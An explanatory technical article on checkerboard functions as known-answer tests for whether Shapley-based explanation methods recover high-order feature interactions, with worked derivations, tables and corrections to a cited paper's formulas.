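# Checkerboard functions as tests of whether explanation methods recover high-order feature interactions

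## What is a feature interaction, and how do explanation methods score one?

Checkerboard functions are artificial functions that researchers use to test methods for explaining machine-learning models. The output depends on several inputs together and, if the inputs are balanced, does not depend on any smaller group of them. Because researchers define the function, they know which inputs an explanation should group together and can check whether a method does so.

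A model here is any function that turns a list of input values, called features, into a number, such as a predicted price or the probability of a diagnosis. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, an introduction to shapiq, a software library for computing such effects, works through the example of California house prices. A house's location depends on both longitude and latitude, so a model has to combine them to price one house near San Francisco at 454,000 dollars and an otherwise similar house, also by the ocean but far from the sought-after areas, at 210,000.

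A smaller example is easier to calculate with:

f(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + x2·x3

In the function x1 + x2·x3, raising x1 by one always raises the output by one, but raising x2 by one changes the output by x3. Because the effect of x2 depends on x3, the term x2·x3 is a feature interaction of order 2. In general, an interaction of order k is a part of the output that depends jointly on k features and that no sum of functions of fewer features can reproduce. The term x1 has order 1, and statisticians call it a main effect.

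### Taking features away

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, for a single prediction. The best-known attribution method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP and many other methods measure how much a feature matters by removing it and recording how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods this way. They differ in how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they condense the results into scores.

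A function of three inputs cannot run on two, so explanation methods usually remove a feature by replacing its value with a stand-in. The features that keep their original values form a coalition, a term from cooperative game theory for players who join forces and share a payoff. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) gives an example with three features. If the input to explain is (t1, t2, t3) and the replacement is (b1, b2, b3), then the coalition {1, 3} stands for the input (t1, b2, t3). There are 2^d coalitions of d features, so three features give eight, from the empty one, where every value is a replacement, to the full one, which is the original input.

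The replacement values can come from a single fixed input, called a baseline, such as all zeros or the average of the data. They can also come from a set of data rows, called a background sample. In that case, the method substitutes values from each row in turn and averages the outputs.

The rule that gives each coalition S a number is the value function v(S). In its interventional form, it draws the replacement values without regard to the features that S keeps:

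v(S) = E[ f(x_S, Z_rest) ]

Here x is the input being explained, Z is a random row of data, and E denotes the average over such rows. The observational form averages only over rows that agree with x on the kept features:

v(S) = E[ f(Z) | Z_S = x_S ]

Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the interventional and observational values agree only when the features are independent. Suppose that x2 and x3 in the running example are standard normal variables with correlation 0.5, that x1 is independent of them with mean zero, and that x2 = 2. The interventional value of the coalition {2} is 0, because x3 averages 0 over the whole dataset, but the observational value is 2, because x3 averages 1 among rows with x2 = 2.

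Each form has a known defect. If a fourth feature x4 is an exact copy of x1 and f ignores it, the observational form gives {4} the same value as {1}, and SHAP-style scores then split the credit for x1 between the two features. The interventional form gives x4 no credit, but it evaluates f on rows where x1 and x4 differ, which never occur in the data. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the interventional form is the right notion of dropping a feature. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argued instead that each form suits a different purpose. For checking an explanation against a known function, the interventional form is the natural choice, since a feature that the function ignores should score zero. The choice matters less in the standard checkerboard test because its inputs are independent.

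### From coalitions to scores

Coalition values overlap. The value of {1, 2, 3} includes whatever x1 contributes alone, and so does the value of {1, 2}. The Möbius coefficient, also known as the Harsanyi dividend, removes the overlap. It is what a coalition adds beyond everything its smaller subsets already contribute:

m(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T)

For a single feature this is m({1}) = v({1}) − v(∅). For a pair it is m({2, 3}) = v({2, 3}) − v({2}) − v({3}) + v(∅). The alternating signs subtract the contributions of the smaller sets and add back anything subtracted twice. The coefficients of all the subsets of a coalition sum to the coalition's value.

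If the inputs in the running example are independent and each has mean zero, then v(∅) = 0, because x1 averages zero and the average of x2·x3 is the product of two zero averages. Keeping only x2 also gives zero, because x2 is multiplied by the average of x3. The last two columns of the table show the values at the input (1, 2, 3), where f = 1 + 2·3 = 7.

| Coalition | v | m | v at (1, 2, 3) | m at (1, 2, 3) |
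|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | x1 | x1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | x2·x3 | x2·x3 | 6 | 6 |
| {1, 2, 3} | x1 + x2·x3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Only two coefficients are nonzero, and they belong to the two terms of the formula. The coalition {1, 2} has a value of 1 but a coefficient of 0, because all of its value comes from x1.

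An attribution has no place for a score that belongs to a pair. It has to hand the 6 to single features somehow, and the most common rule for doing so is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game. It is the average change in v when feature i joins, over all orders in which the d features could join one by one:

φ_i = Σ over all S without i of |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

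Feature 2 in the example can join four coalitions. Joining ∅ or {1} doesn't change the output. Joining {3} or {1, 3} adds 6, with weights of 1/6 and 1/3 respectively, so its Shapley value is 1 + 2 = 3. Feature 3 also gets 3 by symmetry, and feature 1 gets 1, so the scores add up to the output of 7.

The same number comes out of the Möbius coefficients with less work:

φ_i = Σ over all S containing i of m(S) / |S|

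The Shapley formula divides each interaction equally among its member features. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, therefore conclude that the Shapley values at one input are not enough to tell whether a model contains interactions. For example, the function g = x1 + 1.5·x2 + x3 has no interactions, but at (1, 2, 3), with the same zero-mean inputs, its Shapley values are also 1, 3 and 3.

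Splitting an interaction equally between its features can also give a Shapley value of zero to a feature that affects the output. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) gives the example of x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, with standardized inputs whose correlation is 0.3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.7, the main effect of x1 is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its Shapley value is zero.

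### The order of a function and the order of an explanation

An interaction index solves this problem by scoring groups of features as well as single features. The explanation order is the size of the largest group it scores. Shapley values are an explanation of order 1. An explanation of order 2 can assign 6 to the pair {2, 3} and 0 to features 2 and 3 individually, which matches the formula for f.

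The function also has an order, that of its largest interaction, so f has order 2. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that several Shapley-based indices recover a function's effects exactly, under the interventional value function, when the explanation order is at least the order of the function. At lower explanation orders, the missing interactions end up in the scores of smaller groups. But higher-order explanations contain many more scores. With 20 features, an explanation of order 1 has 20 scores, one of order 2 has 210, and one of order 7 has 137,979.

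Some papers define "interaction" more broadly. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) counts a group of features as interacting when the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one feature in the group. Under that definition, d features can interact only if every subgroup of d − 1 of them also interacts. The product x1·x2·x3 therefore contains three pairwise interactions as well as the three-way one. But if the inputs are independent and have zero mean, the Möbius coefficients of all three pairs are zero. A method that reports the pairs is then correct under the broad definition but reports spurious effects under the exact decomposition, which is the standard that a checkerboard test applies.

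### One function, many decompositions

A functional decomposition writes a function as a sum of a constant, main effects, pairwise effects and so on up to the highest order. It may look as if f = x1 + x2·x3 already is one. But for any numbers a and b,

x2·x3 = (x2 − a)(x3 − b) + b·x2 + a·x3 − a·b

With a = b = 10, the function has an interaction of (x2 − 10)(x3 − 10) and large main effects of 10·x2 and 10·x3, but its outputs are unchanged. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows the same freedom for binary inputs. The logical operations AND and OR can both be written as the same main effects plus a weighted XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The weight is negative for AND and positive for OR.

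Functional ANOVA, short for functional analysis of variance, defines a single split that assigns as little as possible to higher-order effects. For independent inputs, every effect must average to zero when any one of its features varies over its distribution, so no part of an effect could be explained by a smaller group of features. In the equation above, a and b must therefore be the means of x2 and x3, and if both means are zero, the product is not split into lower-order effects. Whether an interaction is *pure* thus depends on the data as well as the formula. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) points out that a product of two inputs is a pure interaction only if they are uncorrelated and have mean zero.

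The interaction's share of the variance depends on the means of the inputs. If x2 and x3 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each has mean 1/2, and the product splits into a constant of 1/4, main effects of (x2 − 1/2)/2 and (x3 − 1/2)/2, and an interaction of (x2 − 1/2)(x3 − 1/2). The interaction then accounts for one seventh of the variance of x2·x3, compared with all of it when the inputs had zero mean.

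Choosing a value function v also fixes a decomposition, since the Möbius coefficients of v are the effects in that decomposition. Bordt and von Luxburg showed that value functions and decompositions correspond one to one if the full coalition has the value f(x) and v(S) depends only on the features in S. For independent inputs, the interventional and observational value functions both lead to functional ANOVA. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) also covers the case of a single baseline, which replaces the means. With a baseline of (0, 1, 1) instead of zeros, the effects of f at (1, 2, 3) are a constant of 1, main effects of 1, 1 and 2, and an interaction of 2, and these still add up to 7.

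### Why test on a function with a known answer?

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5. For a trained model, there is usually no way to tell which method is right. A true decomposition exists once the value function and distribution are fixed, but computing it requires an average for every coalition, which means more than a billion averages for 30 features.

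Researchers have mostly resorted to indirect measures, such as how well an explanation reproduces the model's output. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, object that an explanation can reproduce the output and still misdescribe how the model produced it. For example, the scores 1, 3 and 3 add up to 7, but someone who reads them as three separate effects has misunderstood f.

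An explicitly defined function avoids the difficulty if the explanation method runs on the function itself. Training a model on data from the function brings back some of the uncertainty, because the model may have learned something else. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs its synthetic datasets with neural networks whose weights are set by hand, so a method's failure on these networks cannot be due to training.

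Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measured how much interaction scores change when methods are run on a fitted model instead of the true function. He ran the same methods on eight synthetic functions, such as x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4, and on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks fitted to noisy samples from them. On the true functions, a Shapley-based pairwise index always ranked the truly interacting pairs first. On the fitted models, about 95 percent of its top-ranked pairs truly interacted. One function had no interactions. The index scored every pair zero on that function, but on the models fitted to it, the largest pair score was between 1 and 4 percent of the output's standard deviation. Because the index was correct on the true function, these nonzero scores probably come from small interactions the models learned in training.

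Even when the function is known, the correct importance scores depend on the scoring rule. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's true importance as the drop in output when that feature alone is removed. For f at (1, 2, 3), with removed features set to zero, this rule gives 1, 6 and 6. These scores sum to 13, although the output is 7, because removing either interacting feature eliminates the whole interaction, so its full value is counted twice. A benchmark using this rule would mark the Shapley values of 1, 3 and 3 as wrong, even though they are correct under the Shapley formula.

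## What is a checkerboard function, and when does it contain exactly one interaction?

Bordt and von Luxburg define the checkerboard function for inputs with d features, each between 0 and 1. The first k features are active, which means that they affect the output:

B_k(x) = ( ⌊λ·x1⌋ + ⌊λ·x2⌋ + … + ⌊λ·xk⌋ ) mod 2

The parameter λ is the number of cells along each axis. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down to a whole number, so ⌊λ·x1⌋ is the number of the cell that contains x1, counting from 0. With λ = 4, x1 = 0.6 gives λ·x1 = 2.4, which rounds down to cell 2. "Mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2, so the output is 0 if the sum of the cell numbers is even and 1 if it is odd. The other d − k features are part of the input but don't affect the output.

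The paper's formula has a small error in its sum, which runs from i = 0 to k. That would give k + 1 terms, but the features are numbered from 1, so there is no x0. An interaction of order k needs the sum from 1 to k, and the sums in the paper's experiments do have exactly k cell numbers.

### The board in two dimensions

With k = 2 and λ = 4, the function divides the unit square into 16 smaller squares. The bottom-left square has cell numbers 0 and 0, so its output is 0. The squares directly above it and to its right have output 1, the next square on the diagonal has output 0, and the outputs keep alternating in this way across the unit square. With λ = 8, the pattern is that of an ordinary chessboard.

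Suppose x1 = 0.1, which lies in cell 0. As x2 goes from 0 to 1, the output is 0, 1, 0, 1 over four stretches of equal length. If x1 = 0.3 instead, the output is 1, 0, 1, 0. The output averages 1/2 in both cases, so someone who knows only x1 can guess it no better than chance. The same is true of x2, but the two values together determine the output.

In three dimensions the squares become cubes, and in general there are λ^k cells. Crossing from one cell into the next along any active axis flips the output, whatever values the other features have.

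The smallest board has two cells per axis. Values below 1/2 fall in cell 0 and the rest in cell 1, so each feature acts as a bit and the function returns the parity of k bits, which is XOR when k = 2. The paper requires λ > 2, which excludes parity, but the argument for a single interaction also works with two cells.

### Why only one coefficient is nonzero

The decomposition is easiest to derive with signs in place of cell numbers. Let s_i be +1 if x_i lies in an even-numbered cell and −1 if it lies in an odd-numbered one. The product of the k signs is −1 exactly when the cell numbers add up to an odd number, so

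B_k(x) = (1 − s1·s2·…·sk) / 2

Now take a coalition that lacks one of the active features. The interventional value function replaces that feature with a random draw. If the draws are uniform and λ is even, half of them land in even cells and half in odd ones, so the new sign is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the features are also independent, the product of all k signs is then equally likely to be +1 or −1, whatever the remaining signs are, and the average output is 1/2. Only a coalition with all k active features keeps the product at its original value. Therefore

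v(S) = 1/2 + δ if S contains all k active features, and 1/2 otherwise

where δ = B_k(x) − 1/2, which is +1/2 or −1/2 depending on the input.

In cooperative game theory, a unanimity game has value 1 if every member of a fixed group takes part, and 0 otherwise. A checkerboard produces a unanimity game multiplied by δ, plus a constant of 1/2.

The Möbius coefficient is zero for any nonempty group that lacks an active feature, because every value in the alternating sum is 1/2 and the plus and minus signs balance. For the group of exactly the k active features, one value differs from 1/2 by δ, so the coefficient is δ. The coefficient is also zero for any group that contains all the active features and at least one spectator, because each subset without that spectator pairs with the same subset plus the spectator, which has the same value and the opposite sign.

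The table shows this for k = 2, λ = 4 and one spectator, x3. The input (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) has active cells 0 and 1 and an output of 1. The input (0.1, 0.6, 0.9) has active cells 0 and 2 and an output of 0.

| Coalition | v at (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) | m | v at (0.1, 0.6, 0.9) | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1}, {2} or {3} | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
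| {1, 2} | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper gives the single effect of order k as B_k, which leaves out a constant. Its general formula assigns the average output, here 1/2, to the empty coalition, so the effect must be B_k − 1/2. This matters when checking an implementation against the published result. For the half of all inputs where the output is 0, the published result gives an interaction of 0, but a correct implementation returns −1/2.

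A checkerboard is useful as a test because its interaction effect is exactly half a unit in size at every input. Differences in effect size therefore don't make some inputs easier or harder than others. The product x2·x3 with zero-mean inputs is also a pure interaction, but its effect is close to zero whenever either input is, so a method could miss the interaction there and still have only a small error.

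Boards with 2, 4 or 100 cells per axis all lead to the same game, so a method that only uses exact coalition values cannot distinguish them. However, λ does change how often the output flips along an axis, which matters a great deal when a model has to learn the function from data.

"Exactly one interaction" refers to this decomposition. Some papers use a broader definition, under which every pair of active features on the board also interacts.

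### Boards with an odd number of cells

The paper's claim that the function contains a single interaction for any λ > 2 is false for λ = 3. For k = 2, this gives a three-by-three board. The four corners and the centre have output 0 and the other four squares have output 1, so the average output is 4/9. The average is 2/3 when x1 is in the middle column, where two of the three squares have output 1, and 1/3 when x1 is in an outer column. x1 therefore has a main effect of 2/9 in the middle column and −1/9 in the outer columns.

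The cause is that an odd board has one more even-numbered cell than odd-numbered cells, so the signs no longer average zero. They average μ = 1/λ. To see what this does to the decomposition, write each sign as its average plus a remainder, s_i = μ + t_i. The remainder t_i has mean zero and variance 1 − μ², because the square of a sign is always 1. Multiplying out the product of k signs gives one term for each group T of active features, and the effect of that group is

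f_T = −1/2 · μ^(k − |T|) · (product of t_i over the features in T)

For independent features, each of these terms averages to zero when any one of its features varies, which is what functional ANOVA requires. The terms are also uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The share of the variance that belongs to effects of order j is

share(j) = C(k, j) · (1 − μ²)^j · μ^(2(k − j)) / (1 − μ^(2k))

where C(k, j) is the number of groups of j features among k. For λ = 3 and k = 3, the numerators are 512/729 for order three, 192/729 for order two and 24/729 for order one, and the denominator is 728/729. About 70 percent of the variance is then of order three, 26 percent of order two and 3 percent of order one.

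The problem grows with k because the highest order's share of the variance is roughly (1 − μ²)^k. For λ = 3 and k = 7, only 44 percent of the variance is of order seven, while 38 percent is of order six and 14 percent is of order five. The following table gives the highest order's share for several boards.

| Cells per axis | Average sign | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 7 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
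| 3 | 1/3 | 80.0% | 70.3% | 43.8% | 30.8% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 92.3% | 88.5% | 75.1% | 66.5% |
| 9 | 1/9 | 97.6% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| 99 | 1/99 | 99.98% | 99.97% | 99.93% | 99.90% |
| Any even number | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These lower-order effects are part of the exact decomposition, so a method that reports them is correct. But a benchmark with λ = 3 and k = 7 that treats only one interaction as correct would count 126 false effects against a perfect method, one for each smaller group of active features.

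The problem doesn't affect Bordt and von Luxburg's experiments, where λ was 100, so only the stated condition is wrong. It should require λ to be an even whole number, because fractional values don't work either. For example, λ = 2.5 gives two cells of width 0.4 and a last one of width 0.2, so the signs average 0.2.

An even number of cells does not guarantee a single interaction if the data aren't uniform. Suppose the first bit in three-bit parity is 0 with probability 0.6 and the other two are fair. The first sign then averages 0.2, so removing the first feature replaces its sign with 0.2 rather than 0. This leaves 0.2 times the product of the other two signs, which adds an interaction between the *other* two features that holds 4 percent of the variance. If all three bits have the same bias, every group of active features has an effect, and the order-three share drops to 88.5 percent,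 the same as for a uniform board with five cells per axis.

Small imbalances have little effect at low orders. tml-tuebingen's *Example 2*, a documentation page for the software that accompanies the paper, uses the product x1·x2 with normally distributed inputs centred at 0.1. It describes this function as consisting "mostly" of an interaction of order 2. If the inputs are independent and have unit variance, the interaction accounts for about 98 percent of the total variance (1/1.02). The share is the same to within a tenth of a percentage point for a two-dimensional checkerboard whose signs average 0.1.

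### Dependent features

Under the interventional value function, removing a group of active features replaces the product of their signs with its average over the data. The board contains a single interaction at every input exactly when that average is zero for every group, including the group of all k features. This requires the k signs to be independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1, which rules out both dependence and bias. Independent uniform features on an even board meet this condition. A random background sample meets it only approximately, and a single baseline fails it because its signs are fixed at +1 or −1.

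To see what dependence alone does, take k = 2 and suppose that each sign is balanced but the two have a correlation of ρ. The product s1·s2 then averages ρ, and the average output is (1 − ρ)/2. The interventional value function keeps x1 and draws x2 without regard to it, which breaks the link between them and brings the average output back to 1/2. So

m({1}) = 1/2 − (1 − ρ)/2 = ρ/2

and feature 2 gets the same main effect.

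The observational value function only averages over rows that agree with x1. If the dependence between the features runs entirely through their signs, s2 averages ρ·s1 in those rows, and the product of the signs averages ρ·s1·s1 = ρ. The value of {1} is therefore (1 − ρ)/2, the same as the value of the empty coalition, and neither feature has a main effect. Here are the numbers for ρ = 0.5 at an input with the output 1:

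| Coalition | Interventional v | Interventional m | Observational v | Observational m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| {2} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 |

The interventional main effects are ρ/2 at every input, so, oddly, the "effect of x1" does not depend on the value of x1. These effects measure how much breaking the link between the features raises the average output. When ρ = 1, the two signs always agree and the output is 0 on every row of the data, but the interventional function still gives two main effects of 1/2 and an interaction of −1 that cancels them. The observational function gives no main effects or interaction in this case.

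The interventional form can be better than the observational form for dependent features, as an example from Bordt and von Luxburg shows. The function x1 + x2 has no interaction, and with standard normal inputs of correlation ρ, the interventional form correctly returns x1 and x2 as its two effects. The observational form returns (1 + ρ)·x1 and (1 + ρ)·x2, plus an interaction of −ρ·(x1 + x2) that makes the terms add up to the function.

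The observational form does not keep the checkerboard pure once there are three active features. Suppose the signs of features 1 and 2 have correlation ρ, and feature 3 is balanced and independent of both. Keeping only x3 then gives 1/2 − ρ·s3/2 under both value functions, compared with 1/2 for the empty coalition, so feature 3 has a main effect of −ρ·s3/2. If the first two signs nearly always agree, their product is nearly always 1, so the output mostly depends on the cell of x3. The interventional form also adds ρ·s3/2 to each of the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3}, while the observational form leaves both pairs at zero.

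Dependence between a spectator and an active feature is a problem only for the observational form, which gives an unused copy of a feature as much credit as the original. If x1 and x2 are independent on an even board and a spectator x4 copies x1, the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 4} both get the coefficient δ, and the group {1, 2, 4} gets −δ, which removes the double count.

The size of the cells affects how much of the dependence between inputs carries over to their signs. Take two features that are each uniform between 0 and 1, with joint density 1 + (1 − 2·x1)(1 − 2·x2) and so a correlation of 1/3. On an even board with λ cells per axis, the correlation of their signs is 1/λ². It is 0.25 for two cells per axis, 0.06 for four and 0.0001 for a hundred, because neighbouring cells have opposite signs and a smooth density barely changes from one narrow cell to the next. The features depend on each other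 through more than their signs, so the observational form also reports main effects, which vary with x1. At two cells per axis, these reach 1/8 in size, a quarter of the interaction when the inputs are independent. At a hundred, the main effects stay below 0.005 under either value function. A fine board is much less sensitive to this kind of dependence than binary parity is, although no number of cells helps if one active feature is a copy of another.

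## How do Shapley values and interaction indices divide up a checkerboard?

Shapley values divide a checkerboard's single effect, δ, equally among the k active features. Since δ is +1/2 where the output is 1 and −1/2 where it is 0, each active feature gets +1/(2k) or −1/(2k), and each spectator gets zero. With three active features and an output of 1, each active feature gets 1/6.

Removing any one of the three features lowers the average output from 1 to 1/2, and removing the other two as well changes nothing further. But the scores look like three small, separate effects, which would mean that removing one feature lowers the output only to 5/6.

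Shapley values at many inputs reveal more than Shapley values at one. If a function has no interactions, the Shapley value of x1 depends only on x1. On a checkerboard, it is a rescaled copy of the output, so at a fixed x1 it jumps between +1/(2k) and −1/(2k) as the other active features change. Bordt and von Luxburg plotted Shapley values against feature values for a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on US census data and found a similar scatter. The scatter shrank as the explanation included scores for larger groups of features.

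The scatter is a sign that x1 interacts with something, but the size of the group can remain hidden. Take four fair bits and compare two functions:

f = XOR(x1, x2) + XOR(x3, x4)

g = 2 − 2·parity(x1, x2, x3, x4)

Both f and g average 1 and return 2 at the input (0, 1, 0, 1), where every feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. In both functions, if x1 is held fixed at any value, the Shapley value of x1 is +1/4 for half of the inputs and −1/4 for the other half. But f contains two interactions of order 2, while g contains one of order 4.

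### How the indices are defined

Researchers have not settled on one way to extend Shapley values to groups. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, in *SHAP-IQ*, describe the choice as an open question and compare several candidates. All of them build on the discrete derivative, which measures what a group S adds jointly when the features in another group T are already present:

Δ_S(T) = Σ over all L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(T ∪ L)

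If T is empty, this is the Möbius coefficient m(S).

The oldest candidate is the Shapley interaction index, which the game theorists Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999. It averages the discrete derivative over all possible groups T of the other features:

I(S) = Σ over all T outside S of |T|! (d − |T| − |S|)! / (d − |S| + 1)! · Δ_S(T)

For a single feature, this is the Shapley value. For the pair {1, 2} on a three-feature board, T can be empty or {3}, each with weight 1/2. The derivative is 0 if T is empty, because every coalition involved has the value 1/2. If T is {3}, the derivative is δ, because only the full coalition has a different value. The pair therefore gets δ/2, which is 1/4 where the output is 1.

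The three single features get 1/6 each and the three pairs get 1/4 each, which adds up to 5/4, although the output is only 1/2 above its average. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain that the single-feature scores already add up to the full difference, so any pair scores are extra. An index is efficient if all its scores add up to v(all features) − v(∅). The Shapley interaction index is not efficient above order 1, but the following three indices are.

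**n-Shapley values**, which Bordt and von Luxburg introduced, correct the Shapley interaction index for the overlap. At explanation order n, the score of a group S is

Φ(S) = Σ over all K outside S with |S| + |K| ≤ n of β_|K| · I(S ∪ K)

The weights are the Bernoulli numbers (β0 = 1, β1 = −1/2, β2 = 1/6, β3 = 0 and so on), which make the scores add up correctly. Groups of the largest size keep their Shapley interaction index, since for them K can only be empty.

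**The Shapley-Taylor index** gives every group of fewer than n features its Möbius coefficient. It divides each interaction of order above n equally among the groups of size n that the interaction contains.

**Faith-Shap** approximates the value of every coalition by summing scores for the groups of up to n features within that coalition. It chooses the scores that minimize a weighted squared error, with the sums required to be exact for the empty and full coalitions.

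All three give the ordinary Shapley values at order 1. They are also linear in the value function, treat interchangeable features alike, and give zero to any group that contains a spectator. Tsai and colleagues point out that these properties, together with efficiency, allow only the Shapley value at order 1 but many possible indices at higher orders. Each index therefore adds a further requirement, different for each.

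### How high-order effects end up in smaller groups

Bordt and von Luxburg derived a formula for what happens to interactions that are too large for the explanation. In terms of the Möbius coefficients, the n-Shapley values are

Φ(S) = m(S) + Σ over all R ⊃ S with |R| > n of w(n − |S|, |R| − |S|) · m(R)

w(a, r) = Σ from j = 0 to a of C(r, j) · β_j / (r − j + 1)

Each group's score is its exact effect plus a share of the effect of every larger group that contains it and has more than n features, where n is the explanation order. At n = 1, each feature in a larger group R gets 1/|R| of that group's effect, which is the equal split of ordinary Shapley values.

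The published formula for the weight misprints C(r, j) as C(a, j). For a three-way board at order 2, the printed formula gives each single feature a score of +1/24. These three scores and the three pair scores of 1/4 add up to 7/8 instead of 1/2. The corrected weight, w(1, 2) = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, gives each single feature −1/12 and produces the right total. The paper's direct definition in terms of Bernoulli numbers also gives −1/12.

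The recovery theorem follows from the formula. An explanation returns the exact effects if its order n is at least the function's order, because the function then has no effects above order n, so the sum is empty and Φ(S) = m(S). The same argument covers Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, whose scores are also the exact effect plus multiples of effects above order n, with different weights.

It remains to show that a function made of parts with at most n features each has no Möbius coefficients above order n. For each part, any group of more than n features contains some feature that the part does not use. Under the interventional value function, keeping or removing that feature does not change the part's average, so the terms of the alternating sum cancel in pairs. Under the observational value function, knowing the unused feature can change the part's average, so the theorem then requires independent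 features.

The plain Shapley interaction index does not have this property. It gives the pair {1, 2} on a three-way board a score of 1/4 whether or not the explanation also scores the triple.

### A three-way checkerboard at orders 1, 2 and 3

The table shows the scores at an input where an even board with three independent active features has output 1.

| Index | Order 1: each single | Order 2: each single | Order 2: each pair | Order 3: each single | Order 3: each pair | Order 3: triple |
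|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley values | 1/6 | −1/12 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/6 | −1/12 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Where the output is 0, all the signs are reversed. Any number of spectators can be added without changing these scores.

The n-Shapley values are computed from the Shapley interaction index, which is 1/6 for each single feature, 1/4 for each pair and 1/2 for the triple. At order 2, a single feature's value is its index minus half the sum of its two pairs' indices, or 1/6 − 1/4 = −1/12. At order 3, each pair's value is its index minus half the triple's index, or 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. Each single feature's value is its order-2 value plus a sixth of the triple's index, or −1/12 + 1/12 = 0.

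The order-2 Shapley-Taylor index divides the triple's effect among its three pairs, giving each pair 1/6. The single features get their Möbius coefficients, which are zero.

Faith-Shap reaches its scores by a different route. Let a be the score of each single feature and b that of each pair. The scores have to add up to 1/2, so 3a + 3b = 1/2 and b = 1/6 − a. The true value of every coalition with one or two features is 1/2. The explanation misses it by a for one feature and by 2a + b = a + 1/6 for two. With three features, both kinds of coalition have the same weight, so Faith-Shap minimizes

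a² + (a + 1/6)²

The minimum is at a = −1/12, which gives b = 1/4. The explanation needs positive pair scores to reach the output of the full coalition, but these make its values for two-feature coalitions too high. The negative single scores partly offset that. Tsai and colleagues' closed formula gives the same values for a and b.

The nonzero scores in the table are all spurious at orders 1 and 2, and none are spurious at order 3. An explanation of a checkerboard is never partly right, because below order k the group of interacting features has no score.

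### Boards with more active features

n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap agree at order 2 for three active features, but not for more. On a board with k active features, the formulas give the following scores at order 2:

| | Each single | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley values | δ·(1/k − 1/2) | δ/(k − 1) |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2δ/(k(k − 1)) |
| Faith-Shap | −2δ·(k − 2)/(k(k + 1)) | 6δ/(k(k + 1)) |

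In numbers, where the output is 1:

| k | n-Shapley: single | n-Shapley: pair | Shapley-Taylor: pair | Faith-Shap: single | Faith-Shap: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.083 | 0.250 | 0.167 | −0.083 | 0.250 |
| 4 | −0.125 | 0.167 | 0.083 | −0.100 | 0.150 |
| 7 | −0.179 | 0.083 | 0.024 | −0.089 | 0.054 |
| 10 | −0.200 | 0.056 | 0.011 | −0.073 | 0.027 |

A higher explanation order can make the single-feature scores worse. With ten active features, each feature has a Shapley value of +0.05, but its n-Shapley value at order 2 is −0.2, which has the opposite sign and four times the magnitude. The ten single-feature scores then add up to −2 and the 45 pair scores to +2.5. These sums partly cancel to give the correct total of +0.5, but none of the individual scores corresponds to an effect in the function.

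Even at order k − 1, one below the true order, both n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap assign δ/2 to each of the k groups that contain all but one of the active features. A ten-way board explained at order 9 would therefore appear to contain ten interactions of order 9, each half the size of the real ten-way interaction.

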